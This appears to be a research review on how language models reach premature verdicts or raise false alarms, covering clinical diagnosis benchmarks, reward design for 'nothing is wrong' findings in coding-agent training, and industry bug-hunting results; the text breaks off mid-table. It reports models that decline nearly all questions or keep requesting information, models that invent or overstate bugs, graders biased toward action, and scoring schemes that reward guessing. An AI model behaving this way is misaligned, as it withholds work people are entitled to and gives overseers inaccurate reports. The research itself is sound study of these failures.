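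When the models thought step by step, about 82% of their errors came from filling in missing facts with plausible values. Most often, they treated something the case did not mention as absent. For example, if the notes didn't say whether the patient had had a stroke, the model assumed there had been none and added up the score. This assumption is a null finding that nobody had checked. Asking the models to check their answers afterwards did not help.

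A doctor might sometimes make the same assumption with good reason, because a colleague who writes up a patient will usually mention a stroke. The benchmark is also stricter than the action threshold. It counts a verdict as premature if any possible value of a missing fact could reverse it, however unlikely, whereas a doctor may reasonably act on a 98% probability. Even so, a model that assumes a missing fact should say so, because the reader may be able to supply it in seconds.

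### Mistaking many facts for enough facts

ClinDet-Bench has a flaw that the same team later pointed out. They made the incomplete cases by removing facts from complete ones, so the unanswerable cases tended to contain fewer facts. A model could do fairly well just by counting the facts.

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of facts in a case from whether they settle the question. The researchers showed models two incomplete cases based on the same medical score, each missing the same number of facts, and asked which one contained enough information for a verdict. Exactly one did. In some altered versions, they added a relevant fact to one case or the other that left the right answer unchanged. In others, they added irrelevant sentences. The 120 original pairs and eight altered versions of each made 1,080 pairs in all.

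Because each model must choose between two cases, its general willingness to answer doesn't affect the results, and a model that nearly always says "I cannot tell" gains no advantage. Guessing would be wrong half the time. The error rates below are for each model at the highest reasoning setting the researchers used.

| Model | No fact added | Fact added to the sufficient case | Fact added to the insufficient case |
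|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20.0% | 10.8% | 29.2% |

Adding one fact to a case made the models more likely to choose it, whether or not it was the right choice. Watanabe and colleagues call this factor coverage bias. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, adding a fact that didn't settle the choice at least roughly doubled the error rate. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is inconclusive because the model made only 6 errors out of 120 with the extra fact and 2 without it.

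Reasoning made all five models much more accurate. Without it, they were wrong on 34% to 43% of the original pairs, and adding a fact to the insufficient case raised this to between 43% and 53%. The extra fact still led to more errors when reasoning was on. Reasoning did more to reduce the effect of irrelevant text, which made models without reasoning less likely to choose the longer case. Deleting irrelevant text from a patient's notes would therefore not solve the problem, because the relevant facts cause the errors.

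People who know more about a case are usually closer to an answer, so counting facts is a sensible everyday shortcut. It fails when the one fact that matters is missing. A coding assistant might read the bug report, inspect six functions and look through the change history without running the program on the file that crashed. If it concluded that nothing was wrong, that conclusion would look better supported than the same conclusion from an assistant that only ran the program on that file, even though the second assistant has better evidence.

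The experiment used short, artificial cases shown in pairs. Watanabe and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same bias makes a model stop too early when it gathers facts about a single patient one at a time.

### Deciding, asking or handing over

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) came closer to that situation. They took 50 artificial patients from a public dataset and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each patient's record, which made 200 cases. A model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the patient over to a doctor. It did not know how much of the record was still hidden. If it asked, it could choose one of the hidden facts, and then had to give a diagnosis or hand the patient over.

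Given the same information, all three models chose the same action in only 63 of the 200 situations. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information in 65% of the situations and diagnosed immediately in only 18.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash diagnosed immediately in 65% and almost never handed a patient over. Once it had seen three quarters of the record, it gave a diagnosis 92% of the time. GPT 5.6 Terra diagnosed in 53.5% of the situations. It handed the patient over in 25.5%, more often than either of the other models.

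Qwen is the clearest example of a model that kept requesting information. Given the whole record, it still requested another fact in half of the cases, although there was nothing left to reveal. It had no way to detect that, and a real doctor might also want another test. But when Yang and Wu gave Qwen the same complete records with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain, it gave a diagnosis for 44 of the 50 patients and was right about 35 of them. So it could often name the disease from the information it had, and the option to request more made it less likely to name it.

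The questions were of limited use. Qwen reached a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time when it chose which fact to see, compared with 38.1% when the researchers revealed a hidden fact at random, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the fact seemed to make Qwen more willing to give a diagnosis, but those diagnoses were no more likely to be right.

Over all 200 situations, the extra options lowered Qwen's share of correct diagnoses from 52.5% to 39% and barely changed its share of wrong ones, from 16% to 15%. With complete records, however, wrong diagnoses fell from 18% to 4%. Whether the extra options are an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a delayed one, and the study does not weigh one against the other.

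Nobody has labelled the right action for each situation, so the results can't show that Gemini decided too soon or that GPT handed over too often. The settings also differed, since GPT ran with reasoning off and the researchers did not fix a reasoning level for the other two. A stronger experiment would use cases like Watanabe's, where a calculation shows whether the facts are sufficient.

### Keeping alternatives open early on

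A model can apply the stopping rule only if it knows which possibilities remain. Doctors call the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms a differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages, from the first symptoms to the final diagnosis and treatment. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 (HealthManagement, *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*).

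All 21 models failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. They did far better at the final diagnosis, once they had the complete case. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* gives failure rates below 40%, and Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports that models were right more than 90% of the time.

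This fits with premature closure, because a model that settles on one disease early will produce a poor list. But a list is also harder to get right than a single name, since one omission can make it wrong. The gap between the two stages therefore doesn't measure how often the models settled too early. To measure that, researchers would have to check whether a model that left the true disease off its first list still found it when given more facts.

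Other evidence suggests that models can do well with little information. Brodeur and colleagues compared a language model with attending physicians on real emergency patients, and EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that the model's lead was greatest at triage, when the least information was available. At that stage, the model found the right or nearly right diagnosis for 67% of the patients, and the two physicians did so for 50% to 55%. However, a model may name the most likely disease more often than a doctor does and still omit from its differential a dangerous one it hasn't ruled out.

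allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects to how studies of this kind award marks. If the marking scheme gives credit for every useful test a model suggests and takes nothing off for useless ones, the best strategy is to suggest every test there is. A model marked that way loses nothing by failing to stop.

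## Building training cases and rewards

A marking scheme that doesn't penalize useless suggestions does more damage in training than in testing, because training changes the model to score well under it. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train coding agents, a model attempts each task several times and a grader scores the attempts. Training then makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common version, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task.

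If every task contains a real bug, and an attempt earns 1 when the repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, then an attempt that reports no bug always earns 0. Whenever another attempt at the same task succeeds, the report of no bug scores below average and becomes less likely, and no task in the set makes it more likely.

### Training on nothing but faults

Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training of this kind explains their agents' needless edits, but they did not train any models to test this. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, came closer to testing it directly. They trained a small coding model (3 billion parameters) to judge short Python functions. Half of the functions were correct, and the rest were copies with one change that made them fail a hidden test. In one pair, the correct function finds a term of an arithmetic progression by adding (n − 1)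 × d to the first term, and the faulty copy adds (n − 2) × d. The model could answer CORRECT, or answer BUGGY and give an input on which the function fails.

In one run, the training set contained no correct functions. Over 30 training steps, the share of correct functions that the model called correct fell from 80% to 0%. CORRECT still earned a reward throughout the run, so the null finding disappeared without any penalty, simply because BUGGY earned a larger reward on the cases the model saw.

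This was a single run on a small model that gave verdicts and did not edit anything, so it doesn't prove that the same thing happened to commercial coding agents. Bottman and Oblomkov's measurements do suggest why the effect spread to functions outside the training set. In a logic task with the same structure, an early training update on one kind of case moved the model's verdicts on both kinds by about the same amount, and the figures for code were similar. Early training mostly shifted the model's general leaning towards one verdict, much as practice on abnormal X-rays seems to have done to the students in Maastricht.

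### Setting the payments

A developer who includes sound cases has to decide what each verdict earns. Let a reported fault earn 1 if it is real and lose c if it isn't. Let a null finding earn r if it is right and lose m if it is wrong. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected payments are:

- Report a fault: p − (1 − p) × c
- Report nothing wrong: (1 − p) × r − p × m

Reporting a fault pays better when the first line is larger than the second. Gathering the terms in p gives:

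p > (r + c) / (1 + m + r + c)

| Payments | Threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| r = c = 0 | 0 | Report a fault whenever there is any chance of one |
| r = c = m = 1 | 0.5 | Give whichever verdict is more likely to be right |
| r = m = 1, c = 3 | 0.67 | Report a fault only if it is at least twice as likely as not |

The first row describes the usual training set for coding agents, with no reward for null findings and no penalty for false alarms. Raising m makes no difference there because the threshold is already zero.

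This is the action threshold H/(H + B) again. On a sound case, the right verdict earns r + c more than the wrong one, which corresponds to H. On a faulty case, it earns 1 + m more, which corresponds to B. If a team thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it needs 1 + m to be nine times r + c, which gives a threshold of 10%. If r and c are both 1, m should be 17.

Penalties aren't strictly necessary. A reward of 1 for every right verdict and 0 for a wrong one also gives a threshold of 0.5. The most important requirement is that a correct null finding receives some reward.

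### When nobody can check the null finding

A test can show that a program has a fault but can rarely show that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov imitated this limitation by rewarding CORRECT on every function, including the faulty ones, as if the tests had missed the bug. A wrong null finding then earns r instead of losing m. Substituting −r for m and 0 for c reduces the threshold to r. Since a BUGGY verdict earned its reward only if the counterexample worked, p becomes the chance of finding a working counterexample.

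Before this training, 73.5% of the model's counterexamples for faulty functions worked. Reporting a fault should therefore have brought more reward than answering CORRECT if the reward for CORRECT was less than 0.735 of the reward for a working counterexample. When that fraction was about 0.77, the trained model called at most 3% of the faulty functions buggy. When it was about 0.37, the model kept reporting faults and still answered CORRECT for 79% of the correct functions, almost the same as before training.

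When the reward for CORRECT was cut further, to about 0.25, the model flagged 93% of the faulty functions but passed only 45% of the correct ones. The formula predicts no harm on correct functions, since no counterexample to them can work, but the strong incentive to report faults affected the model's answers on those functions too. A second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, behaved in much the same way and passed 52% of the correct functions. Each setting had one run per model, so the exact figures could vary, but developers clearly can't rely on the formula alone, because it assumes that a model treats each case separately and these models did not.

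The logic task offers some evidence that the models could still tell the cases apart. In ten models that had drifted towards the unchecked verdict, a simple readout of the internal activations ranked a random pair of cases in the right order 92% to 99% of the time.

How the model earns the reward also matters. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a checker, which rewarded only valid work, with a lottery, which gave rewards at random but equally often at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs where the unchecked verdict initially earned more reward, all nine lottery runs collapsed into giving that verdict. Five of the nine checked runs recovered, because the model's work improved until it earned more than the unchecked verdict. This suggests giving a large reward for confirmed findings at first and reducing it once the model is good at finding them. On the harder version of the logic task, models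 trained this way gave the right verdict on 78% to 82% of the cases at stake, compared with 20% to 47% for models that had the smaller reward from the start.

A developer who planted the faults knows which programs are meant to be sound, and can reward a report that nothing is wrong only when it is correct. It is harder to tell which programs are sound when the training cases come from real projects.

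### Paying for "I cannot tell"

Much of the research on rewarding restraint concerns uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make up answers partly because tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, mark answers this way.

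One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and to take off 9 points for a wrong answer. For a confidence target t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which makes answering and declining equally good when the model's confidence is exactly t. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varies the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is 0.2, declining is best below 60% confidence.

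Neither scheme would teach a model to report that nothing is wrong. "I don't know" earns the same reward on a sound program as on a faulty one, so a model that has established that the program works gets no more credit than one that never ran it. The reward needs to score "there is a fault", "there is no fault" and "I cannot tell" as separate answers. If "I cannot tell" earns 0, reporting no fault has a higher expected reward than declining when p is below r/(r + m), and reporting a fault does when p is above c/(1 + c).

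With r, c and m all at 1, both limits are 0.5, so "I cannot tell" is never the best answer. If c and m rise to 3, the limits move to 0.25 and 0.75. A model that puts the chance of a fault at 10% should then report nothing wrong, and one that puts it at 50% should say that it cannot tell. With r at 1, "I cannot tell" can be the best answer only if c × m is larger than 1.

Developers' published rules for their models also focus on uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks a confident right answer first and a confident wrong answer last, with declining to answer in between. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. Both rules would support a well-founded finding that nothing is wrong, but a general rule about calibration doesn't specify what a coding agent should do with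 an outdated bug report.

### Training a model to hesitate

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested a method they call reinforced hesitation, which gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. They first trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, each with a different penalty, on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

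With no penalty, the model almost never declined and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models declined selectively, skipping 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. At a penalty of 10, the model at one stage declined 97% of the easier puzzles, but this fell to 10% as training continued. At 20, it declined everything.

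Results were less clear-cut for a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems, and its right answers fell from about 89% to 63%. That is an improvement only if a wrong answer does at least about three times as much harm as a right one does good. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers to 6.25% and right answers only to 87.6%, and most users would probably prefer that to no penalty.

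Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its behaviour changed in the right direction, but only weakly, and it did worse than the separate models. The experiments show that rewards can teach a model to decline when it is likely to fail. But all of the problems had answers, so the experiments didn't test whether the same method would teach a model to recognise a program without a fault.

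### Models that always give the safe answer

Other models risk the same failure as the one that declined every puzzle, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies how it arises. If a model loses points on average when it answers, the fastest way for training to raise the score is to make every answer less likely, including answers the model knows.

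Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which should prevent this. But Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty fails as answers become rare, which is when it is most needed. The push from the reward and the pull back towards the original model shrink by the same factor, and the model gets stuck. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs towards zero, because a model that doesn't answer gets a reward of zero, so training would seem to be going well to anyone watching only the reward.

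The researchers tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of trivia questions it could usually answer and questions it usually got wrong. On 500 held-out easier questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps, though the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%, so penalties on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

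The same could happen with "nothing is wrong", and a realistic base rate of faults makes it more likely. If 5% of the training programs are faulty and r, c and m are all 1, a model that always reports nothing wrong averages a reward of 0.90 per program, while the earlier reviewer with 90% sensitivity and specificity averages 0.80. If half of the programs are faulty, the reviewer still averages 0.80, but the model that always reports nothing wrong averages zero. A balanced training set therefore rewards the model for distinguishing faulty programs from sound ones, even if faults will be rare in its later work.

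Che and colleagues address this by removing the option to decline during training. The model answers every question and gives its confidence, and whoever uses it decides how much confidence is enough. A Brier score rewards accurate confidence by subtracting the square of the error, so a confidence of 0.9 loses 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Correctness has to carry more weight in the reward than the Brier score, because otherwise the model could gain by answering hard questions badly and accurately reporting no confidence in its answers.

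Trained this way, the smaller model passed the confidence threshold on about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, the researchers read its confidence from its internal activations rather than asking the model to state it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a similar method in which the model states its confidence.

Mohamadi and colleagues found the opposite: their method, reinforced hesitation, did better than a stated-confidence method of this kind whenever wrong answers carried a penalty. The two results are compatible, because Che and colleagues chose a mixture on which answering everything loses points. Training pushes models less strongly toward silence when they can earn a positive score by answering. But the model with a penalty of 10 recovered even though answering everything would have lost it points, so an average loss doesn't always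 lead to permanent collapse.

For null findings, the equivalent would be to train a model to give the probability of a fault and let each team set its own threshold for acting. But a probability of 50% might mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the model could not run the program, so the model should also report whether it could make the check that matters.

### Choosing sound and faulty cases

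If the sound programs in a training set are all tidy and the faulty ones are all messy, a model can earn full reward by judging tidiness. The set therefore needs sound programs that look suspicious. For example, a loop that skips the first row of a table is correct if that row holds the column names, though it looks like a common mistake. Other examples are a correct function with an old comment saying it needs fixing, and a program that comes with a confident bug report about behaviour its documentation describes as intended.

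Matched pairs make such shortcuts harder to use. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five models to recognise security flaws. One training set paired each flawed function with its repaired version, and the other paired it with an unrelated harmless function. Models trained on the unrelated functions, without training in step-by-step reasoning, scored high on cases of the same kind but raised many false alarms on repaired code. They had learned what flawed code tends to look like, and repaired code looks much the same.

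Training the models on written explanations reduced these false alarms, but the models also missed more of the real flaws. In their explanations, they still often misread the order in which the code would run or invented behaviour for functions it called. So the drop in false alarms came partly from the models reporting flaws less readily.

*PatchCon* (2026) trains a detector to place flawed and sound functions far apart in its internal representation, and gives extra weight to pairs made up of a flawed function and its own repair. Another option is to reward the model only when it judges both functions in a pair correctly. A model that always gives the same verdict then gets no reward, although random guessing still succeeds on a quarter of the pairs.

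The sound programs in a training set shouldn't all be repaired ones, because a repair can leave traces, such as an extra safety check, that a model could learn to recognise. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on both repaired code and ordinary code that had never had the flaw. The model learns from the repaired code how a flaw differs from its repair, and it learns what ordinary code looks like from the rest.

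Partly fixed programs address the other shortcut, assuming that a bug is gone because somebody has tried to fix it. A developer can make these programs from failed repairs, as Gloaguen and colleagues did. Each bug then gives three cases with the same report: the original program, the program with a failed repair, and the program with the real one. The model should edit the first two and leave the third alone. Since two of the three contain an attempted fix, the model can't work out the answer from the change history alone.

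A few cases should be impossible to settle from the available evidence, so that the model can practise saying it can't tell. Some existing collections contain such cases by accident. Nie and colleagues inspected samples from PrimeVul, a widely used set of security flaws, and found that many lacked the surrounding code needed to judge whether there was a flaw. They added a check for sufficient context, with a language model assisting the human reviewers. Training without this check would have rewarded the model for guessing.

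### Checking that sound cases are sound

A program that passes its tests may still have a bug. If the training set labels such a program as sound, a model that correctly reports the bug loses c.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows that tests can miss many wrong repairs. The researchers checked a collection of repair tasks by hand and machine and wrote extra tests for some of them. The new tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong repairs that had previously passed, yet they lowered the training reward by 13 points. Training with the stricter tests made no detectable difference to how well the model repaired new programs, so wrong labels may do little harm when teaching repair. Wrong labels could matter more for null findings, where the label is the whole answer.

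Developers can reduce the problem by running extra tests on the sound cases and having someone examine any case where several strong models report the same fault. They should also confirm that every planted fault changes what the program does. Bottman and Oblomkov did this by keeping only altered functions that failed a hidden test.

It also helps to specify which fault is supposed to be absent. A repaired program may have a second, unrelated flaw, and a model that points it out has not raised a false alarm about the first. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), a study of security reports written by language models, a model that answers "vulnerable" about repaired code can still get credit if it correctly explains why the repair works or raises a different concern. For flawed code, a correct verdict with the wrong explanation counts as a miss.

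### When the share of faults changes

Training on equal numbers of sound and faulty programs helps a model learn to tell them apart, but it also builds a 50% fault rate into the model's scores. If 80% of the training programs that score 0.8 are faulty, the odds of a fault at that score are 4 to 1. The odds across the whole training set are even, so the evidence in a program with that score multiplies them by 4.

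If only 5% of the programs in the model's later work are faulty, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. The same evidence raises them to 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. A model that reports a fault whenever its score is above 0.5 would report one here, although the program is probably sound. The training score would have to be 0.95 for the real probability to reach 50%.

The simplest correction is to convert the scores after training, but this works only if the model gives a probability rather than just a verdict. Otherwise, the developer can change the rewards and penalties. Sound programs will later be 19 times as common, relative to faulty ones, as they are in the balanced set, so multiplying r and c by 19 corrects for the difference. If r, c and m all started at 1, this gives the correct threshold of 38/40, or 0.95. But Che and colleagues' results are a reason for caution,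 because penalties this large could push the model into always reporting that nothing is wrong.

Both corrections assume that sound and faulty programs look the same in training as they do later. A training set with many deliberately misleading programs breaks this assumption, because ordinary sound programs are easier to recognise. The developer should check the converted scores against a sample of ordinary work. The base rate may also differ between teams, which is another reason to prefer a model that gives probabilities.

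### Learning to leave tools alone

Several experiments from 2026 train models not to use a tool, such as a calculator or a web search, when they can answer without it. A needless search differs from a false alarm but poses a similar training problem. If only the final answer earns a reward, the model loses no reward for taking needless steps.

Penalizing every use of a tool also discourages useful ones. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) added attempts without tools to the group of attempts at each question, so that training could directly compare attempts with and without tools. They also penalized redundant tool use, mainly on easy questions. Tool use was 18% to 25% lower than with ordinary GRPO, and average performance was 7% to 10% higher. Adding attempts that leave the program unchanged might help coding agents in the same way, as long as the training set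 includes programs that need no changes.

In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a small language model judges whether each tool use was necessary, and each unnecessary use lowers the reward by 0.5. Necessary uses get no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the model being trained to use tools for their own sake. This scheme depends on accurate judgments, and a judge given only the question and the tool request may be unable to determine what the model could have worked out without the tool.

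Training may not always be necessary. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that prompts discouraging tool use suppressed necessary uses as well as unnecessary ones. But the models' internal activations indicated when a tool was necessary, and using that signal to steer the response cut tool use by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. As in the logic task, the models' internal state contained a distinction that their behaviour did not follow.

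### Graders that prefer action

When no test can check an answer, developers often use a language model as the grader. If the grader gives higher scores to answers that recommend doing something, training will teach the model to favor them too.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for such preferences automatically. It starts with pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. A second model rewrites the wrong answer to appeal to a suspected bias without changing its conclusion, and the system counts the bias as real if the grader then makes more mistakes. The system identified an "action bias" in several graders. In one of them, this was a preference for specific, actionable advice even when caution would be wiser.

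For that grader, Qwen3-8B, rewriting the wrong answers in this style raised the error rate from 36.7% to 40.5%, or about 24 more mistakes on 620 pairs. Rewriting them to be more elaborate raised it to 46.8%. The evidence for action bias is fairly weak, because the system accepts any increase in errors, however small, and its definition of the bias varies between graders. The pairs also come from general questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, not from cases where the right answer was to do nothing.

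Still, both preferences put a null finding at a disadvantage, because "The program works, and here is the test I ran" is shorter and recommends less than a detailed account of an imaginary bug. A developer can measure the problem by giving the grader some pairs with a brief, correct null finding and a long false alarm, and others with a brief, wrong null finding and a detailed report of a real fault. A good grader should choose the right answer in both kinds of pair.

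Lai and colleagues also found that graders can improve. Training two models on a popular set of human-style preferences raised their error rates as graders from 14.3% to 20.6% and from 21.5% to 23.2%. When the researchers added wrong answers rewritten to exploit the biases, the error rates were 13.3% and 20.3%, slightly lower than before any of this training.

### Rewarding the checking

If the reward depends only on the verdict, a model that correctly guesses "nothing wrong" gets the same reward as one that ran the program. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that training reward verification as well as repairs. Grading the explanation is one way to do this, and *Beyond True or False* shows that it would change the results. Fewer than 30% of the responses in that study reasoned correctly about both the flawed and repaired versions of the same code.

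Explanations can be persuasive without being true, so it is better to reward checks that a computer can run. But rewarding every check would have the same flaw as rewarding tool use, because the model could earn the reward with tests that always pass. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, point out that when coding agents write tests for their own repairs, many incorrect repairs pass. They train the part of the system that checks repairs using both correct and incorrect examples, and give credit to the individual assertions (lines in a test that state what the program should do) that detect the incorrect ones.

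Matched pairs allow the same approach for null findings. Suppose a program once crashed on files with an empty first line, and the training set contains the program before and after the repair. The model sees only the repaired version, reports that the bug is gone and submits the test it ran. The grader runs that test on both versions. A test that opens an ordinary file passes on both, so it is no evidence that the bug is gone. Only a test that fails on the original and passes on the repaired version, such as one that opens a file with an empty first line, should earn the full reward for a null finding.

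## Instructions and checks when the model is at work

Most people who use a model can't retrain it, but they can choose how to word a request and how to check the answer before anyone acts on it. Both choices affect how often the model reports a fault that isn't there and how often it misses a real one.

### Requests that assume a fault

"Find the bug in this function" implies that there is a bug, so answering "there is no bug" looks like a failure to a model that takes the request literally. "Why does this function return the wrong total?" is even more leading because it also specifies the symptom.

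Models often accept the assumptions in a request. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on programming tasks with flawed descriptions. Some descriptions lacked a necessary detail, such as a constant or an operator, and others contained a misleading comment or hint. Each model was given the flawed tasks both as written and with an added instruction to check the description for errors.

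GPT-4.1 pointed out the flaw in 23% of the tasks without the instruction and in 81% with it. o4-mini went from 12% to 71%. DeepSeek-R1 did best without the instruction, at 57%, and rose to 77% with it. All 15 models improved, so they could detect many flaws that they didn't mention unprompted.

However, "check for errors" is a leading request too. Li and colleagues gave that instruction only with flawed tasks, so a model that complained about every description would have scored 100%. The results don't show how many errors the models would have invented in sound descriptions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. FixedBench provides more direct evidence on wording. Permission to change nothing made coding agents leave working code alone more often, but they also left more half-fixed code alone.

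Suppose a customer has complained about an invoice. Instead of "Find and fix the bug in the discount code", a team could write:

> A customer reports that invoice totals are wrong when an order has a discount. Find out whether this happens in the current version. Run the program on the customer's order and on at least three orders with other discounts, and list the totals. If any total is wrong, fix the bug. If all the totals are correct, report that and leave the code unchanged. If you can't run the program, say so.

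This version attributes the claim to the customer and doesn't endorse it. It also makes a null finding and "I cannot tell" acceptable results, each with its own condition. The extra orders are there because a failed repair may handle only the example in the complaint. The list of totals gives the team something to check if the model reports that nothing is wrong. The wording is only an illustration, and a team should try its own version on old reports, including some where the fault is still present.

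### Cloudflare's search of its own code

Cloudflare, which runs security and network services for websites, spent several months testing models on its own software. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's code repositories. Anthropic had given this model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair security flaws.

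Cloudflare generally found that models asked for bugs will find them "whether the code has any or not". The models qualified many findings with words such as "possibly" or "could in theory", and these hedged findings far outnumbered the solid ones. A model can produce a vague finding in seconds, but a person may have to read a lot of code to dismiss it. Mythos Preview produced fewer hedged findings than earlier models and gave clearer steps for reproducing a fault. False alarms were more common in projects written in C and C++, which allow memory errors that languages such as Rust prevent.

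Another problem was that a single session in a repository of 100,000 lines could usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of what needed checking before the model ran out of room for new information. The software then compressed the record of the session and could lose earlier findings. If such a session found no flaws, that would be almost no evidence that the rest of the repository had none.

Cloudflare replaced the single open-ended request with a series of stages. One agent maps the repository and lists the searches to run. About fifty agents at a time then work through the list, each looking for one type of flaw in one part of the code. Each search is narrow because models lost focus when told to find vulnerabilities anywhere in a repository. The company also asks whether the code has a flaw and whether an outsider could reach it as two separate questions, because models answered each one better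 on its own.

Narrow questions also make null findings more precise. Somebody else can check the claim "No flaw of this type in this function." But thousands of separate searches create more chances of a false alarm, as do repeated checks of a single file.

Proof helps sort real findings from false ones. The search agents can write and run a small program that should trigger the suspected fault. If the fault doesn't appear, the model can revise its explanation and try again. A reviewer can judge a finding much faster when it comes with a working demonstration. But a team that discards every finding without one will lose some real faults, such as those that appear only when two operations happen to run at the same time.

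A second agent then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. It uses a different prompt and model, and it can't report findings of its own. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful, and the second agent caught false alarms that the first missed when checking its own work. Because the second agent can only reject findings, it can't add false alarms, but it also can't recover a missed fault and may dismiss a real one.

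The search agents also list the areas they looked at but didn't cover thoroughly, and the system schedules those areas for another search. This counteracts the model's tendency to keep looking for the types of flaw it has already found. The list will omit any area that an agent wrongly judges it has covered thoroughly.

Cloudflare doesn't report false-alarm rates with and without each remedy, and it adopted a better model while it was improving the process, so its account can't show which remedy helped most. The account is still useful evidence of how these problems appear in ordinary work, including the harm that repairs can do. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

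### What a 90.6% success rate leaves out

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for Mythos Preview, the same model as in Cloudflare's account, on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated the severity of 6,202 as high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. So 165 reports were false alarms, and another 493 described real flaws that were less serious than the model had estimated.

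Anthropic's figure is consistent with Cloudflare's complaint about invented bugs. Cloudflare was describing everything that models in general report, while Anthropic's figure covers only the findings that one strong model rated as most serious.

The 90.6% is the share of assessed fault reports that were right. It doesn't measure how the model behaves on clean code, because the assessment covered only cases where the model had reported a flaw. If the model had examined 2,000 sound pieces of code, the 165 false alarms would mean it wrongly flagged about 8% of them; if it had examined 200,000, it would have wrongly flagged less than 0.1%. The share of valid reports would be 90.6% in both cases.

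The share of valid reports also depends on the base rate of flaws, so Anthropic's result doesn't guarantee that nine out of ten reports would be right in a small, thoroughly tested program with few flaws left. The figure also leaves out the flaws the model missed, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the 1,752 reports from the 6,202.

The 90.6% figure is still useful to a maintainer deciding whether to read one of these reports. People now find flaws with AI faster than they can verify and repair them. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, of which 75 had patches by then, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Each false alarm in a queue that long delays the repair of a real flaw.

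### Filtering attempted repairs at Google

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, measured the benefits and losses from filtering. They worked with an agent at Google that tries to fix bugs and sends its patches to developers for review. On 174 bugs reported by people, a single attempt succeeded only 11% of the time, so developers would have spent most of their reviewing time on bad patches.

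The researchers added a filter before the repair and another after it. Before the repair, a model reads the bug report and estimates the agent's chance of success, and the system skips the bug if that chance is below 50%. After the repair, the system runs existing tests. A model then uses the bug report and the original code to describe what a correct fix should do, and judges the patch against that description.

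| Filters | Bugs remaining | Success rate of one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% |
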